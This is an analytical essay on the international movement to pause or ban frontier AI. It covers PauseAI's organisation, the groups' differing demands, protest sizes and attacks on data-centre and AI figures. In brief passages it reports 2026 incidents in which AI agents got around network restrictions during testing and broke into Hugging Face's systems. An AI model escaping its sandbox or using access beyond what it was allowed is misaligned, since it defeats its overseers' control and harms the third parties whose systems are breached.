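# Grassroots campaigns against frontier AI, and whether they could work across borders

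## The movement, its demands and three ways it could work

Since 2023, a loose international movement has campaigned to halt or ban the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Its supporters march past the offices of AI companies, write to legislators and collect signatures. Some worry about jobs, art or the environment, but most of the leading groups fear that companies may soon build machines that nobody can control, and that humanity might not survive. One of these groups, PauseAI, has an organised presence in more than fifteen countries, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

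The campaigners want to stop a race in which American AI companies compete with one another and with Chinese companies, and the two governments also compete. Citizens can usually put pressure only on nearby companies and the government they elect. Whether they could restrain the whole field is a question about political means, separate from whether a pause would be a good idea.

### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some campaigners instead refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI at roughly the human level.

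An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. People outside the protest movement also take the idea seriously. In May 2023, AI researchers and company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

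A pause is a halt to training more powerful general AI systems until developers meet stated safety conditions. People could keep using the systems they already have.

Campaigners argue that a race to build frontier AI makes catastrophe more likely. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training, so engineers cannot simply find a faulty line of code and correct it. Partly for this reason, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, before superintelligence arrives. Competition leaves them less time to solve it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned when he resigned in September 2026 that even worried developers are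 afraid to slow down, because a rival company or country could pull ahead. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, in Common Dreams, collects his words and those of several colleagues. Some critics doubt the danger itself. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, attributes the 2026 security incidents, in which AI models broke out of test environments, mainly to bad engineering, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). BCS, the British professional body for computing, objected instead to the proposed halt, which it dismissed as unrealistic and a gift to bad actors, Fortune (2023) reported. Even people who take the danger very seriously may think it unwise to ask careful developers to stop if careless ones would carry on.

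### From an open letter to a movement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause.

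Two months later the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group's first public action, according to its *About Us* page, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

The Future of Life Institute followed with a much shorter text in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The signatories are an unusual mix. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A list of open letters on the institute's main website gives 134,015 signatures for the statement. One count on the statement's own page was 71,390, including 5,000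 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Neither figure is dated, but the higher one is probably later because petitions normally grow.

The signatories of the 2023 text wanted a six-month pause, and they addressed the AI laboratories first. The 2025 signatories wanted a prohibition with no end date, which in practice only governments could impose.

### Who is who

Some of the groups recruit ordinary people to protest or contact their representatives. Others employ professional staff to brief politicians and draft policy. The first kind hope to become "mass" movements, but their marches have so far drawn only hundreds of people.

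PauseAI belongs with the groups that recruit. It is a federation of national chapters, which volunteers largely run, under a small paid team that Maxime Fournes leads. PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, and da Rui and Fournes stress that it has its own leadership and its own approach. (Outsiders can be forgiven for missing this, as PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters.)

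Stop AI is smaller and more confrontational. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, the two men started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. This account appears in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* from Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics whose publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute.

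Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco and elsewhere. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. They want a popular movement open to every sort of complaint about AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

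ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are professional advocacy groups. ControlAI grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023. Its staff lobby legislators and hold no demonstrations. Its best-known success is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British Parliament.

The newest campaign falls on both sides of this division. Team Human began on 3 October 2026, led by more than 60 video creators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Supporters sign online, and the center has promised to take their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The center also sponsors some of the creators' videos on AI safety, though the campaign says nobody was paid to join, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

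Da Rui and Fournes explain how such different bodies fit together with a theory from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements, who held that a durable movement needs people in four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate, change agents organise those citizens, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda from the margins. PauseAI claims the role of change agent for itself and assigns ControlAI and MIRI that of reformer. It runs protests but rejects the role of rebel, because it wants its marches to show the size of a respectable constituency. Da Rui and Fournes concede that the scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it conveniently gives PauseAI the unfilled role. Still, it explains why PauseAI asks for a treaty but spends so little of its time writing one.

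### What they ask for

The demands overlap in spirit and differ a good deal in content.

| Demand | Main backers | Who would have to act | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause under a global treaty | PauseAI | Governments, ideally every UN member | When developers can guarantee safety, under democratic control |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | Governments | On scientific consensus and public support, in the institute's wording |
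| Conditional pause | Stop the AI Race | The heads of all major AI companies | Not specified |
| Permanent ban on AGI | Stop AI | Governments | Never |
| Legally binding citizens' assemblies | Pull the Plug | A government willing to obey the assembly | Whatever the assembly decides |

PauseAI has spelled out its demand in the most detail. Under its proposal (PauseAI, 2024), all UN member states would sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve large training runs before they began. States would forbid any general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developer could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training took over 10^25 elementary calculations, or if experts expected its capabilities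 to exceed GPT-4's. Companies have long since released stronger models, so this limit would now cover every training run at the frontier. It would not cover narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images.

The labels "pause" and "ban" make these demands sound more different than they are. PauseAI's pause has no time limit, and the group accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never let training resume. The institute's prohibition could be lifted if certain conditions were met, and only Stop AI rules out ever lifting the restrictions.

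The groups differ more sharply on scope. PauseAI would halt all stronger general models, while ControlAI would ban superintelligence and leave the rest of the industry alone. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, however, asks for a slowdown. Signing one of these texts is therefore poor evidence that someone supports another.

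The short statements also gain broad support by leaving out details. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the 2025 statement "would not feel nice to sign", as the blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball has a point. Bannon and Prince Harry can agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but they might not agree on who inspects the computers, which draft treaties have to settle.

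The conditional pause and the citizens' assembly work differently from the other demands. A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop if every other major developer credibly stops too. Stop the AI Race presents this as its only demand, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), and asks the head of every major laboratory to make the promise publicly. The promise requires little of a company until all the others have joined. A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary residents, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and reach a decision. Pull the Plug wants that decision to be legally binding. Its demand is about who should decide, and an assembly might well let the companies carry on.

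### Three routes

Suppose that a campaign of this kind succeeded. Who would have done the restraining?

Acting without states means that citizens restrain AI through companies, staff, markets or monitoring, with no government decision. For example, engineers could refuse to build the systems, investors could withdraw, or company heads could promise one another to stop while citizens monitor them.

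Campaigners might act through third states. They would win rules from smaller states or local authorities that are not leading the race, and those rules would then constrain the leaders. One example is the bill to prohibit superintelligence that Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. According to Miotti, it would ban the technology at home and oblige the United Kingdom to champion an international ban.

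Campaigners could also act on the rivals by making the competing governments themselves accept restraint. At present, the rivals that matter most are the United States and China.

The same act can belong to different routes depending on where it happens. Writing to a legislator in Brussels is an attempt to act through third states, while writing to a member of the US Congress is part of an attempt to act on the rivals, which also requires action in Beijing. California is harder to place because it is a local authority, but PauseAI's proposal singles it out as the home of virtually all the leading AI companies, so a law made there could reach them without any decision in Washington.

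Of the five demands in the table, only the conditional pause could in principle come about without government involvement. PauseAI's treaty requires the signatures of both rivals, and a worldwide prohibition requires either their consent or pressure strong enough to replace it. A permanent ban requires a law, and an assembly with legal force requires a state that agrees to obey it.

Even its backers do not rely on it. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that by July 2026 Trazzi's group was also calling for an international agreement that would cover Chinese models. In mid-November its supporters rallied in San Francisco, before a meeting of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, to ask the two presidents for a treaty banning superintelligence. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, explained that if only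 Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does (AFP report in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026).

PauseAI's leaders reason similarly. Their 2024 proposal urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause at once, but added that nobody could expect a country to keep pausing for long while others continued training. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes were calling for a treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They list five conditions for getting a treaty, and think a popular movement can supply three of them: a visible public mandate, political will in several major powers, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into action. The other two are agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course and a technical framework that is ready to use. They acknowledge that "we cannot deliver a pause unilaterally". Team Human's organisers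 likewise write that "no one can stop alone" and that governments exist for such cases.

The claim that citizens could restrain frontier AI without states is therefore stronger than the one the movement's leaders usually make. It could still be true, since campaigners can misjudge their own powers, and the hunger strikers of 2025 targeted the laboratories rather than any government, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out. But PauseAI mostly offers evidence that protest sways politicians, which does not support the stronger claim. Anyone defending that claim would have to explain how citizens could hold every major developer, including the Chinese ones, to a halt that no law requires.

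## How the movement is organised across countries and how fast it grows

Each of the three routes needs organised people in particular places. PauseAI has tried to build a single organisation across many countries and has explained in some detail how it recruits. Da Rui and Fournes believe nobody else is doing this across continents, although one reader of their post replied that ControlAI is.

### How a volunteer becomes a chapter

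Joep Meindertsma recruited PauseAI's first members on Discord, an online chat service, and held weekly calls there. Volunteers in other countries, most of them new to organising, then started groups on their own, usually by handing out flyers or writing to policymakers. Some groups ended when one or two people got busy or moved away. Da Rui and Fournes call this early growth "a bit of a random walk".

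The German chapter now follows a routine for starting local groups. The leader is either a willing volunteer or someone the chapter finds in local AI safety circles. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans the first event, travels to the city and helps with flyers and online publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call. The national chapter tracks the group's results and keeps it going if its leader leaves.

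The Federation Charter, which PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, sets out the rules for joining the wider organisation. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the head of the national chapter, or from PauseAI's organising director, before it can use the organisation's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is a formally recognised body with a core team that has shown it can sustain campaigns. Chapters get more help from the global team and bear more responsibility for the movement's reputation. To get a small grant, a volunteer must first sign PauseAI's volunteer agreement, and a chapter must sign a memorandum of understanding. The organising director and the chief executive then decide who gets the money.

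Each chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to these texts but not contradict them, and it decides almost everything else itself. The French chapter, for example, devised its own campaign around the G7 summit and then turned it into a kit for other chapters to reuse.

The global organisation's main sanction against a chapter is to revoke its licence to use the PauseAI name. Da Rui and Fournes also want the global organisation to control the chapters' web domains and social media accounts, but they had not finished arranging this by summer 2026. They hope these powers will let PauseAI grow quickly without any chapter drifting into general hostility to technology or into violence.

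This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. People who lose the right to use the name can continue under another, as the founders of Stop AI did when they split off. PauseAI US shares the name but is outside the federation. One reader told da Rui and Fournes, correctly it seems, that the public will credit or blame the two organisations together, whatever their legal status, unless one changes its name.

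### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI plans to grow through what da Rui and Fournes call recursive organising. A chapter leader teaches other people to do the work, then helps the best of them to lead in turn. They note that Ella Baker built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

Having organisers train new organisers is attractive because the growth compounds. If every organiser trained one more every six months and nobody left, ten organisers would become 160 in two years. This is only an illustration, and people do leave. If PauseAI hired its organisers instead of relying on volunteers, it would have to fund a salary for each one.

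Much of the training happens at conferences called PauseCon. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, where PauseAI offered workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organising. Within weeks, participants had founded a Belgian chapter and started a project in which volunteer lawyers explore lawsuits over government negligence on AI risk.

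The Australian chapter has seven regular volunteers, all self-taught, who together put in about 40 hours a week. It applied on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, for money to send two people to PauseCon. Those two would have to train the other Australian volunteers within four weeks of the conference, and the chapter would have to book at least ten meetings with members of parliament in the following six months.

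Da Rui and Fournes also cite research on why people join movements. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having more ties to other participants and more experience of organising, rather than stronger convictions. If AI campaigns work similarly, having a friend in the local group will do more to get someone to protest than reading another alarming article.

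This is decent evidence about how people join, but weak evidence about how fast a movement can grow. Da Rui and Fournes report that the 2025 volunteers trained a second and a third generation, but not how many dropped out. PauseAI had no actual participation numbers until it introduced a tool for emailing politicians after the change of leadership in December 2025.

### Money, staff and the map

PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 over about three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. According to Fournes, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024.

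About two years after its founding, PauseAI had more than 600 members. It then received a grant from the institute and advertised four paid posts. Since December 2025 it has been led by a small paid executive team, which reports to a board and replaced an unwieldy leadership group of around twenty people. The French chapter, the first to support itself, has over a hundred paying members and its own payroll.

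Other groups also depend on a few donors. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, which had three employees in summer 2026. Pull the Plug has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian article from early October 2026.

In summer 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. The organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes later told a reader that a newly promised donation should fund it for another two months, until December. If no more money arrived, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

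It is unclear whether more money has arrived. PauseAI UK was still marching in late November, but that is poor evidence about the global team's finances, because a chapter can continue without the team that helped start it. A director of the Australian chapter wrote that his volunteers did not depend on the global team's money and would carry on without it.

The movement has spread gradually. PauseAI had chapters in 13 countries when it advertised its paid posts. In a February press release, PauseAI (2026) claimed to be active in more than 14 countries, and Formosa Deportiva put the figure at 17 by early October.

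As of summer 2026, these campaigns had no organised presence in Asia. Twelve PauseAI chapters took part in its first coordinated campaign, which concerned an AI summit in India, where PauseAI had no chapter. Da Rui and Fournes were making contacts in the region and said they would focus on founding chapters there if they had about $1 million a year.

The federation has no branch in China or the United States, and larger marches in London would not change that. This gap matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to influence the two rivals.

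### The size of the marches

Crowd figures for these protests come from reporters, who usually estimate, and from organisers, who have an interest in a high count, and the two can differ widely. Financial Express reported about 400 people at the San Francisco march on 11 July, while Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200.

Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco again on 17 September. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen, while Africanews (2026), in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, reported "dozens".

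On 14 November the group held rallies in about twenty cities, including Montreal and Berlin. An AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, gives figures for San Francisco and Paris. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026), published before the Paris march, describes the organisers' planned route from the American embassy to the Chinese one. London held a march a week later, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak covered.

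| Date | City | People | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer; PauseAI gave "more than 300" |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly | Pull the Plug, a co-organiser |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organiser |
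| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen, or "dozens" | Torrez; Africanews |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | Clémence Peyrot, director of the French chapter |
| 21–22 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

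These figures are good enough to show roughly how big the marches were. None drew a thousand people by anyone's count, and Transformer called even the February crowd tiny by London's standards. The figures are much less useful for measuring growth, because half of the 2026 marches have either two figures that differ by a large factor or a single figure from an organiser, and the latest London turnout was described only with one vague word.

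Counting one city at a time can also hide growth. If each of the eighteen or so cities without a figure for 14 November drew thirty people, which is a guess, the day's total would be nearly 800, more than any single march in the table.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months, though it admits that the fit is very rough. Its leaders expect more and more people to worry about AI as it improves, and hope to get them to join marches.

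If the claim is right, a crowd doubles every seven months, so N people grow to N × 2^(t/7) after t months. A crowd of 300 in February 2026 would reach about 730 in November and 10,600 after three years. Reaching 100,000 would take 8.4 doublings, or 59 months, which is January 2031. Starting from the organisers' figure of 500 instead of 300 brings that date forward by only five months.

The claim looks reasonable over the long run. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023. If a handful means ten, turnout doubled every 6.7 months on average to reach 300 by February 2026. That rate is uncertain because a handful might mean five, and because the first protest's location makes the comparison weaker.

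Growth looks faster in London alone. If "a few dozen" means forty, the crowd there grew more than sevenfold in eight months, doubling in under three months on average. However, the February march was a joint event with Pull the Plug and other groups. Adding another group's supporters increases turnout a lot the first time, but organisers cannot repeat that increase every seven months with the same partners.

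The formula gives 730 for November, but the reported turnout of "hundreds" is too vague to test it, since that could equally mean 300, which would be no growth. The counts for San Francisco are better, and they do not follow the formula. Starting from nearly 200 in March, it would give about 430 by mid-November, but AFP counted about 150. PauseAI UK never said that its rule applied to California, but if attendance grew because AI was improving, one would expect it to grow in San Francisco too.

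Even if the movement doubles every seven months, it will not draw its first crowd of 100,000 before the end of the decade. Such steady growth is too slow for the campaigners' own timetable. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass within two or three years, and Jacob Coxon warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### Waiting for the whirlwind

They therefore need sudden growth, which can come from a trigger event, a public shock that brings many new people into a movement at once. Da Rui and Fournes take their account of such events from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016), which describes a "moment of the whirlwind". After a shock, crowds far larger than the movement's standing membership take part, and politicians may briefly accept demands they had always refused. A movement can exploit this only if it already has organisers and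 a clear demand. PauseAI has prepared a rapid-response system for such events and first used it when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

The second half of 2026 was a fair test of the theory. In July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Coxon resigned and gave his warning.

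According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The implied starting rate of about 50 a week is plausible, since da Rui and Fournes had earlier reported around 200 applications a month, or a little under 50 a week. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, published by srednja.hr, credits the sign-up figures to the Guardian and reports that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia.

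One man's resignation therefore coincided with a far larger surge than the break-in did. A former insider's prediction that everyone will die may be easier to grasp than a security report, or he may have spoken to people whom the earlier news had already alarmed.

Protests increased. In August, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and wished the company a happy "Rogue Day" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, but no head counts are available. In mid-September, about a hundred people demonstrated against an AI industry summit in Montreal (Barrett, 2026, *« L’IA est une arme contre la population civile »*). They were not a pause group, but Maari (2026), in *« On vit dans une dystopie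 »*, places their protest in a growing wave of opposition that followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's departure.

San Francisco has crowd counts from both before and after the shocks, and they don't show turnout rising. The largest crowd marched on 11 July, before the public knew about the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. About two dozen people turned out in September, soon after Coxon's warning. The day before, Max Blair, one of the organisers, had told the local television station KTVU that he hoped for "a groundswell of public support".

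Timing explains some of the difference in turnout. The September march began at nine on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, while the July and November marches were on Saturdays. But November's crowd was also smaller than July's, whichever July figure is used, despite four more months of bad news and an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

Yeni Şafak mentions the summer's incidents as background to the November march in London, which might make that march look like better evidence for the theory, but it is unclear whether the incidents brought the marchers there. One person its reporter interviewed, a 33-year-old named Chris, called the cybersecurity worries important but separate from his main fear, superintelligence. Without a proper count, nobody can tell whether the crowd was larger than in February.

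The shocks of 2026 multiplied sign-ups and may have helped protests spread to more cities. There is no good evidence that they made any single crowd larger, and no sudden surge of protest followed. Crowds might have shrunk further without the news, but it is impossible to tell from head counts.

McAdam's findings suggest why a rise in sign-ups might not bring a similar rise in marchers. Someone who fills in a form after reading about Coxon may not know any other member. PauseAI's 681 recruits, if spread evenly over 17 countries, would come to about forty per country, scattered among many towns. Da Rui and Fournes had already admitted in the summer that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in. On this view, organisers may still turn the recruits into marchers, but it will take months of phone calls and meetings, and the window the Englers describe is brief.

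Defenders of the theory may be right that the shock was too small or the movement not yet ready. But if they explain every disappointing turnout this way, no result could count against the theory, so it would help to name a test in advance. PauseAI could publish how many of the people who joined in the week of Coxon's warning are still active a year later, and how many of them have recruited someone else.

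## Alliances with other critics of AI, and the cost of militancy

A director of PauseAI's Australian chapter, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI are much less interested in extinction, its main fear, than in other complaints about AI. He thought there was a real risk of PauseAI becoming a general anti-AI group.

The campaigners therefore have to decide how widely to recruit. A narrow movement would talk almost only about extinction and loss of control, while a broad one would also take up jobs, art, surveillance, war and the environment. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that political leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, a list da Rui and Fournes borrow. Recruiting broadly adds numbers but strains unity. Militant campaigners who go to jail for the cause plainly show commitment, but the public may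 stop thinking them worthy.

### What breadth brings and what it costs

Other critics of AI can already organise on a larger scale than the pause groups. In November 2026 a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres planned actions at 85 places in 16 countries over two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). A week later, the pause campaigners held a day of rallies in about twenty cities.

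People with something to lose now may also be easier to mobilise. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish movements whose members defend their own interests from "ally" movements, which stand up for somebody else. They think the first kind has usually done better, and worry that much of the public sees the campaign against extinction as the second kind, on behalf of future generations. Hollywood's writers and actors had an obvious stake in AI when they went on strike in 2023, partly over machine-written scripts and digital copies of performers. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, argues in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that such grievances remain scattered, and that campaigners should connect them as climate activists connected theirs.

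Alliances are difficult because people with different grievances want different remedies. Suppose a parliament made AI companies pay illustrators for the pictures used in training. That might satisfy the illustrators, but the companies would carry on building more powerful systems. PauseAI's pause would leave today's image generators running, so an illustrator who marched for it would gain very little. Stop Dirty Data Centres wants a moratorium on large data centres in Europe until governments set clearer rules. Its concerns, as Tom's Hardware reports them, range from energy bills to mental health and do not include superintelligence.

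Some potential allies even regard talk of extinction as part of the problem. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out that "AI" has no single meaning. Protesters may have in mind a chatbot, a surveillance camera or a film robot. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that attacking all of these at once helps to create the impression of one powerful, autonomous thing, which is how the companies like to advertise their products. They add that company heads who warn of catastrophe are also vouching for the power of their technology.

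This is a fair criticism of a placard that reads "Stop AI", but it applies less to PauseAI's written proposal, which identifies the systems to be stopped partly by their size and the computation used to train them. Even if company heads profit from talking about extinction, that does not make them wrong. But a campaigner who hopes to recruit critics like Luccioni and LaCroix has to expect to argue with them about the danger as well as the remedy.

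### The London march

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug tried out a broad alliance in London in February 2026. Their march passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and its speakers had very different concerns. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Transformer reported that Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three makers of picture books had come because they believed AI was stealing their work. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Many people brought up water and data centres. The environmental group Global Action Plan supported the march and was coordinating data-centre protests that weekend.

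Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". That is true only in very general terms, because a licensing scheme, a citizens' assembly and a global treaty would each slow down something different.

Da Rui and Fournes say that during the discussion that closed the day, people who had come because of present harms converged on the demand for a pause of their own accord. If so, a broad crowd can supply supporters for a narrow demand, and breadth is much less of a worry. The evidence is thin, though. PauseAI was one of the organisers, and da Rui and Fournes give no count of opinions before and after. Transformer describes small groups discussing their fears, with respectful disagreement welcome, and doesn't mention any agreement on a pause.

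The march shows that two groups can protest together while keeping separate demands. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug said that nobody had to choose between present harms and future catastrophe. This was easy to say while the government was offering neither group anything. If ministers granted a legally binding citizens' assembly, Pull the Plug would have what it asked for, but PauseAI would still not have a pause.

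PauseAI was happy to march with Pull the Plug, but it keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling. Da Rui and Fournes fear that the public will see PauseAI's members as enemies of technology, and they think that impression would be slow to reverse. They also write that parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they don't want PauseAI to be labelled the same way. They are also wary of what they call the inflammatory and occasionally violent ethos of the anti-AI scene.

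PauseAI still recruits on other issues. Its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. In France the campaign brought in six partner organisations and collected over seventy testimonies. The Australian volunteers take a similar approach when somebody raises data centres. They try to stick to the facts and then bring the conversation back to extinction.

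PauseAI recruits broadly but keeps its demands narrow. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on volunteers to keep repeating a message when, if the Australian estimate is right, half of them joined for other reasons. One reader of da Rui and Fournes' post complained that the British chapter was already much less focused on extinction than the Australian one.

### Stop AI's blockades and its missing founder

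Stop AI has a narrow demand and confrontational methods. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away. Prosecutors said the protesters refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Someone then cut the chains. The blockade took place on a Saturday, so it can hardly have disrupted OpenAI much.

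Police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024. The first to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college professor. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who had given the keynote at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament, testified as an expert witness. The jury still convicted her of four misdemeanours, namely interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*).

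The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and her lawyer expected her to serve seven. It also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was due to start her sentence on 14 August 2026. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

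By then Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall instead. Kaufmyn explained that legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", a good argument that PauseAI also makes.

Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, in late 2025 after he punched a fellow leader in a dispute about the organisation, according to that leader. Kirchner disappeared within days. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Nobody has shown that he harmed, or tried to harm, anyone at an AI company.

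### Attacks on people and property

Two attacks in April 2026 were far more serious than a blockade. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had publicly supported a data centre in his district. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". As of late October police had not reported an arrest, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

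Four days later someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he smashed the glass doors there with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Fox LA, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*). He has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. In June police were looking into whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

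His known connection to PauseAI was slight. He had posted on the group's public chat server, where in early December he wrote that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) concludes that he was "likely a Pause AI follower", but a few posts are poor evidence that he belonged to the organisation or acted on its behalf. PauseAI has since removed his account. Stop AI also condemned the attack and said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with the group was involved (Common Dreams, *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO*, 2026).

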